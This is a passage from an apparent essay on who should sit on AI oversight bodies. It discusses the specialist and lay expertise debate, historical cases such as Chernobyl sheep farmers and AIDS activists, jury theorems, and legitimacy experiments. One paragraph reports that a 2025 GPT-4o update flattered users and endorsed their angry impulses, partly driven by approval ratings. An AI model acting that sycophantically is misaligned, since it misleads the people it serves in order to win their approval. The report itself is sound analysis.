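Some seats therefore require technical skill, but deciding who has it is harder. When Collins and Evans wrote, their field had spent thirty years showing that scientists rely on ordinary judgement and often overlook what other people know. That work gave good reasons to let more people into technical decisions, but no basis for setting a limit. Collins and Evans call this the "Problem of Extension" and propose to solve it by asking what each person has specialist experience of.

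Collins and Evans took their categories of expertise from their own fieldwork. A sociologist who starts to study a laboratory has no expertise in its science. With enough time there, the sociologist can gain interactional expertise, the ability to hold a conversation about the work that the scientists find interesting. Contributory expertise is enough skill to add something to the science. On an AI oversight body, an engineer who designs evaluations has contributory expertise. A civil servant who has followed evaluations for years may have interactional expertise, enough to understand a dispute between two testers and notice an evasive answer, but not to run the test.

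Collins and Evans argue that only people with relevant specialist experience should settle technical questions, whether or not they hold certificates. Scientists outside their own specialism have no more authority than other citizens, so on their view a distinguished roboticist has no special standing on whether a language model is deceptive. Uncertified people with the right experience do belong in the discussion as "experience-based experts", but Collins and Evans stress that these are small groups, not the public at large. Experience alone is not enough either, because people can do something often without becoming experts at it.

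Having a stake does not make somebody an expert. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying hill farms and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would immediately acquire the owners' rights, but the knowledge of sheep would stay with the farmers. Stakeholders can also have a solicitor represent their interests, whereas people with a skill must exercise it themselves.

In the hiring example, a jobseeker who knows only that the software rejected him has a stake but no expertise. One who has taken dozens of timed tests with a screen reader has a skill that few developers share, and she can probably explain exactly where the test goes wrong. The lawyer who has represented rejected applicants for fifteen years lacks that skill, but she may have picked up enough interactional expertise from her clients and the vendors' witnesses to translate between them.

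The limit applies only to technical questions. Collins and Evans leave the political side of a decision to stakeholders and citizens, and Collins's later work, according to Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, treats the final decision as always political. The weak point is the border between the two, because, as the British sociologist Brian Wynne objected in 2003, they took for granted which issues are technical. Whether hiring software "works", for example, seems technical but depends on what "works" means. A vendor may mean that its scores match managers' later ratings, while applicants want to know whether it turns away people who could do the job. Somebody has to choose between those meanings before any expert can answer the question, and specialist experience does not give anyone the right to make that choice alone.

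### The sheep farmers

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes the best-known case of expertise outside the profession. It draws on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain had deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Scientists first said there would be no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. The scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely.

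The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which lock caesium away so that plants cannot absorb it. The fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to roots, so grass took it up and the lambs ate it again. Researchers, not the farmers, found this error over the next two years, as they looked for the reason contamination had not fallen. The farmers knew about sheep, grazing and managing a hill farm. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open fell would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

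Collins and Evans read this as a meeting of two groups of specialists, each with part of the answer. Only one group needed enough interactional expertise to absorb what the other knew. In this case that had to be the scientists, who made little effort to acquire it.

The farmers' knowledge had little effect at first. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes what followed. Farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who stayed on farms and admitted uncertainty, and they helped the teams that measured the animals. In a 1997 consultation, farmers and other stakeholders rejected many alternatives to the controls, partly because feeding or dosing the sheep would have spoiled the meat's natural image. The restrictions lasted until June 2012. Farmers and their unions kept questioning them, but the government was able to lift them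 because of a new calculation by radiation specialists, who found that even people who ate the most of this lamb would receive at most about a fifth of the usual yearly reference dose. Farmers discussed that finding with officials and scientists at a workshop in 2010.

### Patients who learned the science

AIDS activists in the United States got much further. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995) describes how they changed the trials that tested AIDS drugs. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often excluded people who had taken other medicines and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took them during a trial. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join the trial of a drug he hoped would help because he had already tried another one. The activists knew how patients reacted to such rules. Some lied to get in, others broke the rules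 once they were in, and some trials offered so little that hardly anyone joined, so the effort to keep the data clean was making them less reliable.

That knowledge alone did not get the activists into the discussions. They also learned virology, immunology and statistics from scratch. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, began by listing all the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. One researcher recalled that a medical student would have been punished for a lecture like Harrington's first one to the government's trial network, but said he had since become an important contributor. The activists also exploited a dispute among researchers, some of whom already preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice.

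AIDS activists won broader entry criteria for drug trials, more varied participants and permission for participants to take other drugs during the trials. They also became full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research.

The activists' influence came only partly from expertise. More than a thousand people had demonstrated at the drug regulator's headquarters in 1988 and again at the Institutes in 1990, and researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules. Jobseekers have no comparable leverage over vendors of hiring software, which processes their CVs whether they co-operate or not, so a delegate for jobseekers might be much easier to ignore, even if she were equally well informed.

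Most of the leading AIDS activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men. One later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Learning the science also opened a gap between these self-taught experts and the rest of the movement, and some of them came to accept the strict trial designs they had once attacked. An oversight body that trains its lay members for two years should expect them to become more useful in technical arguments and less typical of the people they came from.

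### Looking for an AI equivalent

There are few well-documented cases from 2025 or 2026 of affected people finding a fault that an AI system's developers had missed, but two come close.

HMRC, the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began using Home Office travel records for large-scale checks on whether claimants had moved abroad. The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025) describes the case of Mark Toal, a Belfast nurse whose family had taken a holiday in England in 2022 and travelled through Dublin because flights were cheaper. The records showed their flight from England to Dublin but not their journey home, because nobody checks passports on the Irish land border. HMRC stopped the payments in October 2025. The BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments* reports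 that the MP Dáire Hughes took up the cases of 14 families. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later told Parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry had been eligible.

These families knew something that HMRC's records did not show. But HMRC had reason to suspect a fault, because its own pilot had produced an error rate of almost 80% in Northern Ireland, according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*. It is also not clearly an AI case. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) lists it as an AI incident but says only that AI or algorithmic decision-making was "likely" involved, and Marks told MPs that HMRC takes no automated decisions to end entitlement. The case does show why one affected person may find it hard to prove a fault. The Toals could see that HMRC was wrong about them, but it took a news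 organisation and HMRC's own figures to show that it was wrong about nine in ten of the Northern Irish families it had questioned.

The other case definitely involves AI, and it offers evidence both for and against users' expertise. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Users' thumbs-up ratings had probably helped cause the problem, and the small group who tried the update before release had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the users' approval. Users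 as a group noticed the flattery once millions of them had met it, but the few who met it early had approved of the update.

### Where to set the threshold

Even a body made up only of competent, honest specialists would face choices that their skill cannot settle. Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. Software scores each claim from 0 to 100, and the office freezes payment on every claim above a threshold until somebody has checked it. Specialists test two thresholds and find the following.

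| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest claimants frozen | 4,950 (5%) | 495 (0.5%) |
| Share of frozen claims that are fraudulent | 15% | 55% |

Producing these numbers takes skill, and a layperson who guessed them would be wrong, but choosing a column takes a different kind of judgment. Lowering the threshold from 85 to 60 catches 300 more frauds and freezes the payments of 4,455 more honest people, about fifteen for each extra fraud.

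Putting a price on fraud and checks still leaves someone to judge how much harm a wrongful freeze does. If the average fraud costs £2,000, the lower threshold saves an extra £600,000. It also requires 4,755 more checks, which cost £237,750 at £50 each. That leaves £362,250, or about £81 for each additional honest claimant whose payment the office freezes. The lower threshold is therefore worth it only if a wrongful freeze does less than £81 worth of harm, and data scientists aren't trained to judge whether it does. HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants by April 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). That is about £63 each, but it covers only people who asked and could show loss or distress.

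Claimants know more than the specialists about how much harm a frozen payment does. For one family it is a nuisance, and for another it means missing the rent. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) describes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother whom an algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities wrongly marked as a fraudster. The authorities ordered her to repay €30,000, and she ended up relying on food banks. How to weigh harm to innocent people against savings to the public is a moral question, and nobody has special knowledge of it. Some people will refuse to weigh the two at all. Others will accept the weighing but object if most of the 4,455 come from one group, such as families who live near a land border.

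The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to someone else. That could work for the benefits office, if a minister decided how bad a wrongful freeze would be and the specialists estimated the probabilities. It works less well for a panel that must give a verdict. A member of the EU's Scientific Panel who puts the chance of a concrete risk at 10% still has to decide whether that justifies an alert, which depends on how she weighs a missed danger against a false alarm.

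Skill can also improve the options. In its pilot, HMRC compared the travel records with payroll data and removed 12% of the matches before contacting anyone. It dropped this check for the full launch, largely because it was using temporary staff who could not do it. The National Audit Office found that officials took such decisions at an operational level without enough scrutiny. The share of investigated cases that turned out to be ineligible fell from 54% to 38%, although other changes make the comparison rough. Since March 2026 HMRC has restored the early check and given claimants a month to reply before it stops payment, which makes each wrong flag less harmful. A claimant on a supervisory board might well have asked for both measures in August 2025, and so might a good auditor.

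### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The American philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone entitles them to make the others obey. A dentist who is right that you would be better off without a tooth still needs your consent to pull it. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Any actual list of wise rulers would fail this test, because people could reasonably suspect that those on it shared biases nobody had yet identified.

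In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, which means giving more political power to people who know more. He agrees that superior knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but asks what gives the ignorant such a right. He argues that citizens can object when incompetent people make high-stakes decisions for them, just as a defendant can object to a jury that did not understand the evidence. If everyone else's right to rule also depends on competence, experts need no special right.

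Brennan has the stronger case on technical findings. If lay members outvoted the testers on whether a model had seen the test questions in training, the public could fairly complain. But his argument gives specialists no advantage in choosing between 60 and 85, because they are no more competent than lay members at weighing a family's missed rent against public money. Estlund's objection concerns the power to command, and most AI oversight bodies only advise. The objection applies again when officials adopt that advice without examining it.

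### Experts who depend on the industry

An expert appointed for independent judgement adds little if their next job depends on the company under review. This problem is unusually large in AI. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people finishing AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Many academics also have ties to industry. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies.

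These figures are between one and six years old, and none of them shows that money changed anyone's judgement. They do show that a body that refused everyone with a financial tie would lose much of the talent, including many people who have worked on the largest models. The need for access can also create a tie, since a university researcher who wants to study an unreleased model needs the developer's permission and may hesitate to criticise the developer.

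Recusal, in which members with ties to a company stand aside, works for decisions about that company alone. If six of a panel's ten members have ties, two to each of three developers, eight members can still rule on any one developer's model. But all six should stand aside from a ruling on how to test every developer's models, which leaves four people to decide. Recusal therefore fails for general standards, which probably matter more than any single ruling.

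Disclosing conflicts of interest lets every member stay on the panel, but it protects against biased advice less than it seems to. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Conflict-of-interest law usually requires disclosure anyway, and disclosure does let outsiders spot a panel whose members all have the same funder.

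Of the three remedies, only public research posts add to the supply of independent experts, while recusal and disclosure just manage the shortage. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, employs its own technical staff to test advanced models. Such posts are expensive because companies can pay far more, and the staff still depend on developers for access to the models. They also answer to a government that may want the industry to grow.

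Under Collins and Evans's distinction, the shortage is less severe than it looks. The staff who run the tests need contributory expertise, and the public should pay for them. Most members who judge the results need only interactional expertise, which people can acquire and maintain outside the companies if they keep talking to the people who do the work. Company engineers can explain their systems to the body and answer its questions without having a vote.

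## Does a mixed body judge better than a body of specialists?

Giving some of a panel's seats to people from outside the profession adds their knowledge but removes that of the specialists they replace. Whether this improves the panel's verdicts depends on who knows what, and Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 can be used to work out the answer for a particular panel.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied how far to trust a majority verdict. Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers. Let n be odd, so that they cannot tie, and let each person have the same probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is then

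P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly k members are right. If p is above one half, P rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, the same logic runs backwards and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

This only works if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Each member must also do better than a coin toss, and their errors must be independent, so that one member being wrong doesn't make the others more or less likely to be wrong.

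The weak point of jury theorems is their assumption that members judge independently, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Jury Theorems* (2021), explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because people who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake if they have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. Experts on an AI panel will often have read the same developer's test report.

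### A nine-seat panel

If a panel of nine experts answers factual questions about hiring software, such as whether a particular test rejects qualified applicants unusually often, the majority is right when at least five of them are. Assume each expert is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. There are 126 ways to choose five people out of nine, so the probability that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or 17.2%. The same calculation gives 26.7% for six, 26.7% for seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for nine. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for each expert alone.

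The experts could instead share a blind spot. On four questions in five, each expert would be right 80% of the time. The remaining fifth would concern something none of them has learned about, such as how the tests behave with a screen reader. There, each expert would be right only 30% of the time because the usual methods point to the wrong answer. Each expert would still average 70% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). The panel would be right 98.0% of the time on ordinary questions but only 9.9% of the time in the blind spot, where voting amplifies the shared mistake. Overall, it would be right 80.4% of the time (0.8 × 98.0% + 0.2 × 9.9%).

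Testing these experts one at a time would not reveal the panel's ten-point drop in accuracy, because they would still score 70% individually. Adding more experts of the same kind does not help. A panel of 25 is still right about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every blind-spot question wrong.

Next, suppose outsiders who are right 55% of the time on every question replace four of the experts. The panel's accuracy is the total probability of all combinations of correct experts and correct outsiders that reach five votes. Accuracy in the blind spot rises to 28.4% because fewer members share the mistake. But accuracy on ordinary questions, which are four times as common, falls to 89.6%, so overall accuracy drops to 77.4%.

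Suppose instead that the four newcomers are jobseekers who have taken dozens of these tests with a screen reader. They are right 80% of the time in the blind spot and 50% of the time on everything else. The panel's overall accuracy is then 80.7%.

| Panel | Ordinary questions | Blind spot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent experts | 90.1% | (none) | 90.1% |
| Nine experts with a shared blind spot | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
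| Five of those experts, four outsiders right 55% of the time | 89.6% | 28.4% | 77.4% |
| Five of those experts, four people who know the blind spot | 86.9% | 56.0% | 80.7% |

The two groups of newcomers are almost equally accurate on average, at 55% and 56%, but adding one group lowers the panel's accuracy by three points, while adding the other raises it very slightly. New members improve a panel's judgement only when they know things the experts miss, and being sensible and unbiased is not enough.

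Even well-chosen newcomers barely improve the panel's accuracy in this example, and the result depends on the size of the experts' blind spot. If the blind spot covers a tenth of the questions, replacing four experts with jobseekers lowers accuracy from 89% to 84%. If it covers three-tenths, accuracy rises from 72% to 78%. The two panels are equally accurate when it covers just under a fifth. The number of jobseekers matters much less. When the blind spot covers a fifth of the questions, a panel with one to four jobseekers has an accuracy between 80.7% and 81.1%.

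Voting is a poor way to use what the jobseekers know, though. If the members could recognise blind-spot questions and left them to the four jobseekers, with a coin toss to break ties, the jobseekers would get 89.6% of those questions right. The five experts would decide the ordinary questions and get 94.2% of them right, so the panel would be right 93.3% of the time overall.

That is optimistic, because people usually do not know where their own blind spots are. But the gap between 81% and 93% suggests that most of the benefit of a mixed panel has to come from discussion, in which a jobseeker explains to the experts why their method fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that members gain little from deliberation unless they draw on different sources or reason differently.

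### Does diversity trump ability?

In Condorcet's model, voters each give one answer and never build on each other's ideas. Lu Hong and Scott Page built the best-known model of a group that does. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they reported that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem-solvers beat a team of the best individuals. People often shorten this to "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the result to argue for replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones, so it is also relevant to seats filled by lottery.

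Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation behind the claim. They placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random height from 1 to 100, which represents the quality of an answer. Each problem-solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 checks the point four ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with twelve and five, and repeats the list until none of its steps leads upwards. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and they take turns until none of them can move higher.

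The nine solvers with the best individual scores reached an average height of 92.53 as a team. Nine random solvers reached 94.82 and did better on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes. The best solvers did worse because they were too alike. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 on their lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that each solver sometimes fails to reach the best answer, that one solver is better than all the others, and that wherever one solver gets stuck on a lesser answer, another can find a better one. Under these assumptions, a large enough team drawn at random from a bigger pool will beat an equally large team of the pool's top performers.

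The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that this result, in which a diverse team beats a team of the best solvers, nearly restates its assumptions. Her illustration uses six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who together always find the best answer. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the fifty best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. In the model, fifty copies do no better than one, and one sometimes fails. The diverse team therefore wins because it contains the best solver plus all the others. Real hiring doesn't work this way, because applicants are not identical copies of one another.

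Thompson also objected that the theorem was false as stated, because a solver can get stuck between two equally good answers, and that it needs an extra condition to rule this out. She tested whether diversity made the random teams succeed. If it did, teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity should have done even better, but they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation showed the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms.

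The replies to Thompson are only partly convincing. Page had already dealt with tied heights in a 2007 book, and Grim and colleagues regard the simulation as the main result and the theorem as a supplement. They also have a good answer on randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so it rates 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones, so the benefit does seem to come from variety in methods.

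But Grim and colleagues found that the result reverses under fairly small changes. In the original simulation neighbouring points have unrelated heights, so a solver who does well on one landscape is lucky rather than expert, and no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that good answers tended to lie near other good answers. Skill then carried over from one landscape to another, and beyond a modest level of smoothness the team of top performers won, though its lead was small, for example 0.760 to 0.756. The comparison shifted back towards random teams when solvers had a wider range of step lengths to draw on, when all members proposed answers at once, or when teams were larger. Mixed teams of top performers and random solvers often did better than either kind alone.

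Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sides with Thompson against these replies. Under the theorem's assumptions, Romaniega points out, any large enough random team always finds the right answer and always ends up unanimous, which seems unrealistic for real committees. Romaniega then allows members to block each other's suggestions and proves the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity. Romaniega does not claim that this new theorem applies to society either, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, likewise concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

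So these models cannot justify a particular number of seats for jobseekers or any other group. They do support a narrower claim, which the nine-seat panel also illustrates. Choosing the nine applicants with the highest individual ability can produce a panel whose members all get stuck at the same point. The remedy is to include people who use different methods, and they may or may not come from different social groups.

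The kind of question also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more on hard technical problems. On that evidence, an AI oversight body might want a mixed group to estimate how many people a system will harm and specialists to work out why it crashed.

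### Disputes about values

Condorcet's voters and Hong and Page's solvers all face a question on which some answers are better than others, no matter who judges them. The Hong-Page theorem explicitly requires every solver to rate every answer in the same way, a condition Romaniega lists first among its assumptions.

The benefits office choosing between fraud thresholds of 60 and 85 does not meet that condition. A member who worries most about families missing their rent will move the threshold up to 85, and a member who worries most about fraud will move it back down to 60. Hong and Page's teams stop when nobody can find a better solution, but these two would never stop, because each thinks the other's threshold is worse.

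Condorcet's formula fails here for a similar reason. A vote of six to three for 85 shows what most of the panel prefers, but p, the chance that a member chooses correctly, has no value unless one of the thresholds is correct. Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems could apply even on fairly modest versions of that view. But somebody would still have to show that the panel's members choose correctly more than half the time, and there are no established answers to check their choices against. On choices like this, the argument for seating claimants has to rest on their right to be heard or on what the public will accept, not on accuracy.

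### Consumers and patients on drug committees

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the country, are a good place to look for evidence. They mainly consider whether a drug is safe and effective, which is mostly a factual question. Most members are physicians or scientists. Drug committees also have a consumer or patient representative who can vote, while on medical device panels these representatives can speak but not vote.

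Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, reviewed transcripts of meetings held from 1998 to 2005 by a random sample of six of the 16 drug committees and five of the 18 device panels. The sampled committees and panels considered 89 products and cast 866 votes. On the drug committees, consumer representatives voted for approval 75% of the time (27 of 36 votes), compared with 73% for physicians (210 of 288), 73% for scientists with doctorates (67 of 92) and 80% for physicians who also had a research degree (71 of 89). All three patient representatives who voted were in favour.

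Consumer representatives therefore dissented about as often as the doctors did, but the study could have detected only a large difference. If the 36 votes are treated as independent, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 86%. Several of the consumer representatives also had nursing, public health or doctoral degrees, which may have narrowed the gap. Similar average rates do not mean that the two groups opposed the same drugs.

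The committees' votes were rarely close, and about two-thirds of their recommendations to approve a drug were unanimous. In the transcripts, members voiced serious doubts about a product and then voted for it, and some spoke openly of pressure to agree with their colleagues. Zuckerman concluded that many committees were rubber stamps. Her organisation, a health and safety non-profit, was calling for stricter rules, which may have influenced her conclusion but doesn't affect the vote counts.

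The Arthritis Drugs Advisory Committee looks most like the panel with the blind spot. Its members cast 81 of 83 votes for approval, including unanimous votes for the painkillers Celebrex in 1998 and Vioxx in 1999. Researchers later linked both drugs to heart attacks and strokes, and the maker of Vioxx withdrew it. Because those two votes were unanimous, any consumer or patient representative who took part also voted yes. Zuckerman suggests several possible reasons, including reassuring company data and long-term risks that had not yet appeared. If so, a lay member reading the same documents would have had no better chance of spotting the danger than the physicians and scientists. Someone who had taken either drug for three years might have noticed a problem, but both drugs were new.

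The study did not measure whether a consumer representative had ever changed a result. Their vote must rarely do so, because one vote in about ten decides the outcome only when the others split almost evenly. But the FDA usually follows the committee's advice. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports research by Daval and colleagues in which the FDA followed the committee in 262 of 298 votes (88%), and in 142 of 147 when the committee favoured a first approval. A representative who persuades colleagues in the discussion can therefore have an effect that a count of votes would miss.

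### Lay members of ethics committees and clinic boards

American hospitals and universities have boards that review research on human subjects before it starts. Each board must include a member who is not a scientist and one with no tie to the institution, and the same person can be both. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* summarises mixed findings from several studies of these members. At the National Institutes of Health, 28 non-scientists on 14 boards said they contributed actively to decisions and that the others listened. Most saw the consent documents, which explain a study to its participants, as their main responsibility. In studies at academic medical centres, non-scientists and outside members felt badly prepared and not respected. Members of every kind were unsure what these seats were for.

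These answers describe how people felt, and a member can feel heard without changing anything. The wider literature has the same limitation. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on research ethics review, of which 103 reported the views of board members and 45 analysed who sat on the boards. Only seven studied research participants, the people the boards exist to protect.

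It can also be hard to keep lay members, or to find people who really are lay. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a survey of 84 committee chairs, notes that community representatives are especially difficult to retain. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining an American board as its community member after more than fifty years as a research scientist, 25 of them spent on such boards. He was probably very useful, but comparing that board's decisions with those of an all-scientist board would reveal little about laypeople.

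A few projects have measured how long each group speaks in meetings. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes an American clinic's advisory board of administrators, staff, clinicians and patients, which worked on helping smokers to quit. Administrators spoke for 19% of the total meeting time and patients for 6%, although patients' speaking time doubled in the last meeting. Speaking time was more balanced on the two community boards on COVID-19 in *Using ethnographic approaches to document, evaluate, and facilitate virtual community-engaged implementation research*. On one, community members spoke for 18% of the time, clinic staff for 20% and public health officials for 14%. On the other, community members spoke for 30%. Community members were most active in discussions of what contributed to a problem or how to measure success, and officials spoke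 more in discussions of what should be done.

All three boards are small and work in health care, and speaking time is only a rough measure of influence. Still, the contrast suggests that the topic and how a meeting is run strongly affect how much the lay members say.

### How far this carries over to AI bodies

The arithmetic applies fully to factual questions about AI, since it holds for any panel that votes, but the data it needs are missing. To know whether four jobseekers would improve a panel, one needs to know how often its experts are wrong together, and that requires questions whose answers eventually become known. For drugs, side effects and withdrawals provide some of those answers. With hiring software, a rejected applicant usually never learns whether a person would have decided differently, so an expert panel could be wrong for years unnoticed. A shared blind spot is therefore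 more likely to last, which is a reason to look outside the profession, but it is also harder to prove that an outsider has found one.

The findings about lay members carry over less well to AI panels, but the discouraging ones probably apply more strongly. A non-scientist can judge a consent form as well as anybody because it is written for laypeople. Since an evaluation report on a frontier model is written for specialists, a lay member of an AI panel is likely to feel even less prepared than the ones at the medical centres. But a delegate who uses the hiring software every week has seen it at work, an advantage the consumer representatives who voted on Vioxx could not have had with a new drug.

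The EU's arrangement doesn't test the theory, because the stakeholders and the independent experts sit in separate bodies. Members of the Advisory Forum don't vote on whether the Scientific Panel should issue an alert. If a disability organisation on the Forum learned that a model failed for people with unusual speech, it would have to inform the Panel another way, such as through a joint meeting or an opinion the Commission had requested.

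Later researchers will also need records of how individual members argued and voted. Zuckerman could count the consumer representatives' votes only because the FDA publishes a full transcript of each committee meeting. The Commission's published reports on the Panel's and the Forum's November meetings are short summaries that don't include this information.

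## Does giving groups a seat make decisions more acceptable to the public?

One argument for seating claimants on a body that sets a fraud threshold is that the public may accept the threshold more readily if claimants helped set it. This is a claim about perceived legitimacy, which researchers mostly test with survey experiments in which people judge made-up decisions that differ in who took part.

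In a vignette experiment, participants read a short account of a decision in which, for example, the committee is randomly described as eight men or as four men and four women. The two groups of readers are otherwise alike on average, so if one finds the decision clearly fairer, the committee's make-up is the reason. A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features of the account at once, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately and see, for example, whether people care more about who sat on the committee or about what it decided.

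### Interest groups at hearings

Rasmussen and Reher, in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran conjoint experiments with 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany in 2019. Respondents read about two proposals, tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and limits on sugar in drinks, which parliament had either passed or rejected after a hearing. Parliament had invited business groups and cause groups (environmental or consumer organisations) in equal numbers, more of one kind than the other, or no groups of either kind. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair and democratic and took everyone relevant into account.

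Inviting equal numbers of cause and business groups raised the rating by 0.95 points compared with inviting neither. Inviting more cause groups than business groups reduced that gain by about a third (0.33 points), and inviting more business groups reduced it by about half (0.49 points).

Respondents also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the decision. Each step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" added 0.16 points, or about 0.65 from one end to the other. Leaving everybody out therefore lowered ratings more than reaching a decision the respondent strongly disagreed with. But the questions were about the process, and people might weigh the outcome more heavily if asked whether they would tolerate the decision.

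Respondents in Britain and the United States also said how rich each kind of group was and how well it represented society. Those who saw no difference between business and cause groups barely minded which kind dominated a hearing. Those who thought business groups were far richer, or far less representative, rated a hearing dominated by business 0.8 to 1 point below one dominated by cause groups. People seem to object to extra access for groups that already have plenty of influence.

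Respondents rated the process lower when business groups outnumbered cause groups at the hearing, even if parliament then did what the cause groups wanted. Ratings were a further 0.13 points lower when business groups also got the decision they wanted. On this evidence, a panel of engineers that protected disabled jobseekers well might still look unfair because no disabled jobseeker took part.

Witnesses at a hearing are not members of a body, but two studies that Rasmussen and Reher review come closer to testing membership. In laboratory experiments with students, Terwel and colleagues (2010) described a fictional advisory body on carbon capture. Students were less willing to accept a decision if only industry or only environmental groups had taken part, and it made no significant difference which side was missing. Beyers and Arras (2021) asked about EU regulatory agencies and found that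 consulting only business looked no more legitimate than consulting neither business nor consumer groups. If people knew about the AI Act's rule that commercial and non-commercial interests must balance on the Advisory Forum, they would probably like it.

### Women, men and quotas

Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018), in *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, gave a representative sample of Americans a newspaper story about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing penalties for sexual harassment. The committee was either all male or half female, and it either raised or lowered the penalties. Both men and women thought the process fairer, trusted the institution more and were more willing to go along with the decision when the committee was half female, whether it raised or lowered the penalties. The committee's make-up changed opinions of the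 decision itself only when it lowered the penalties.

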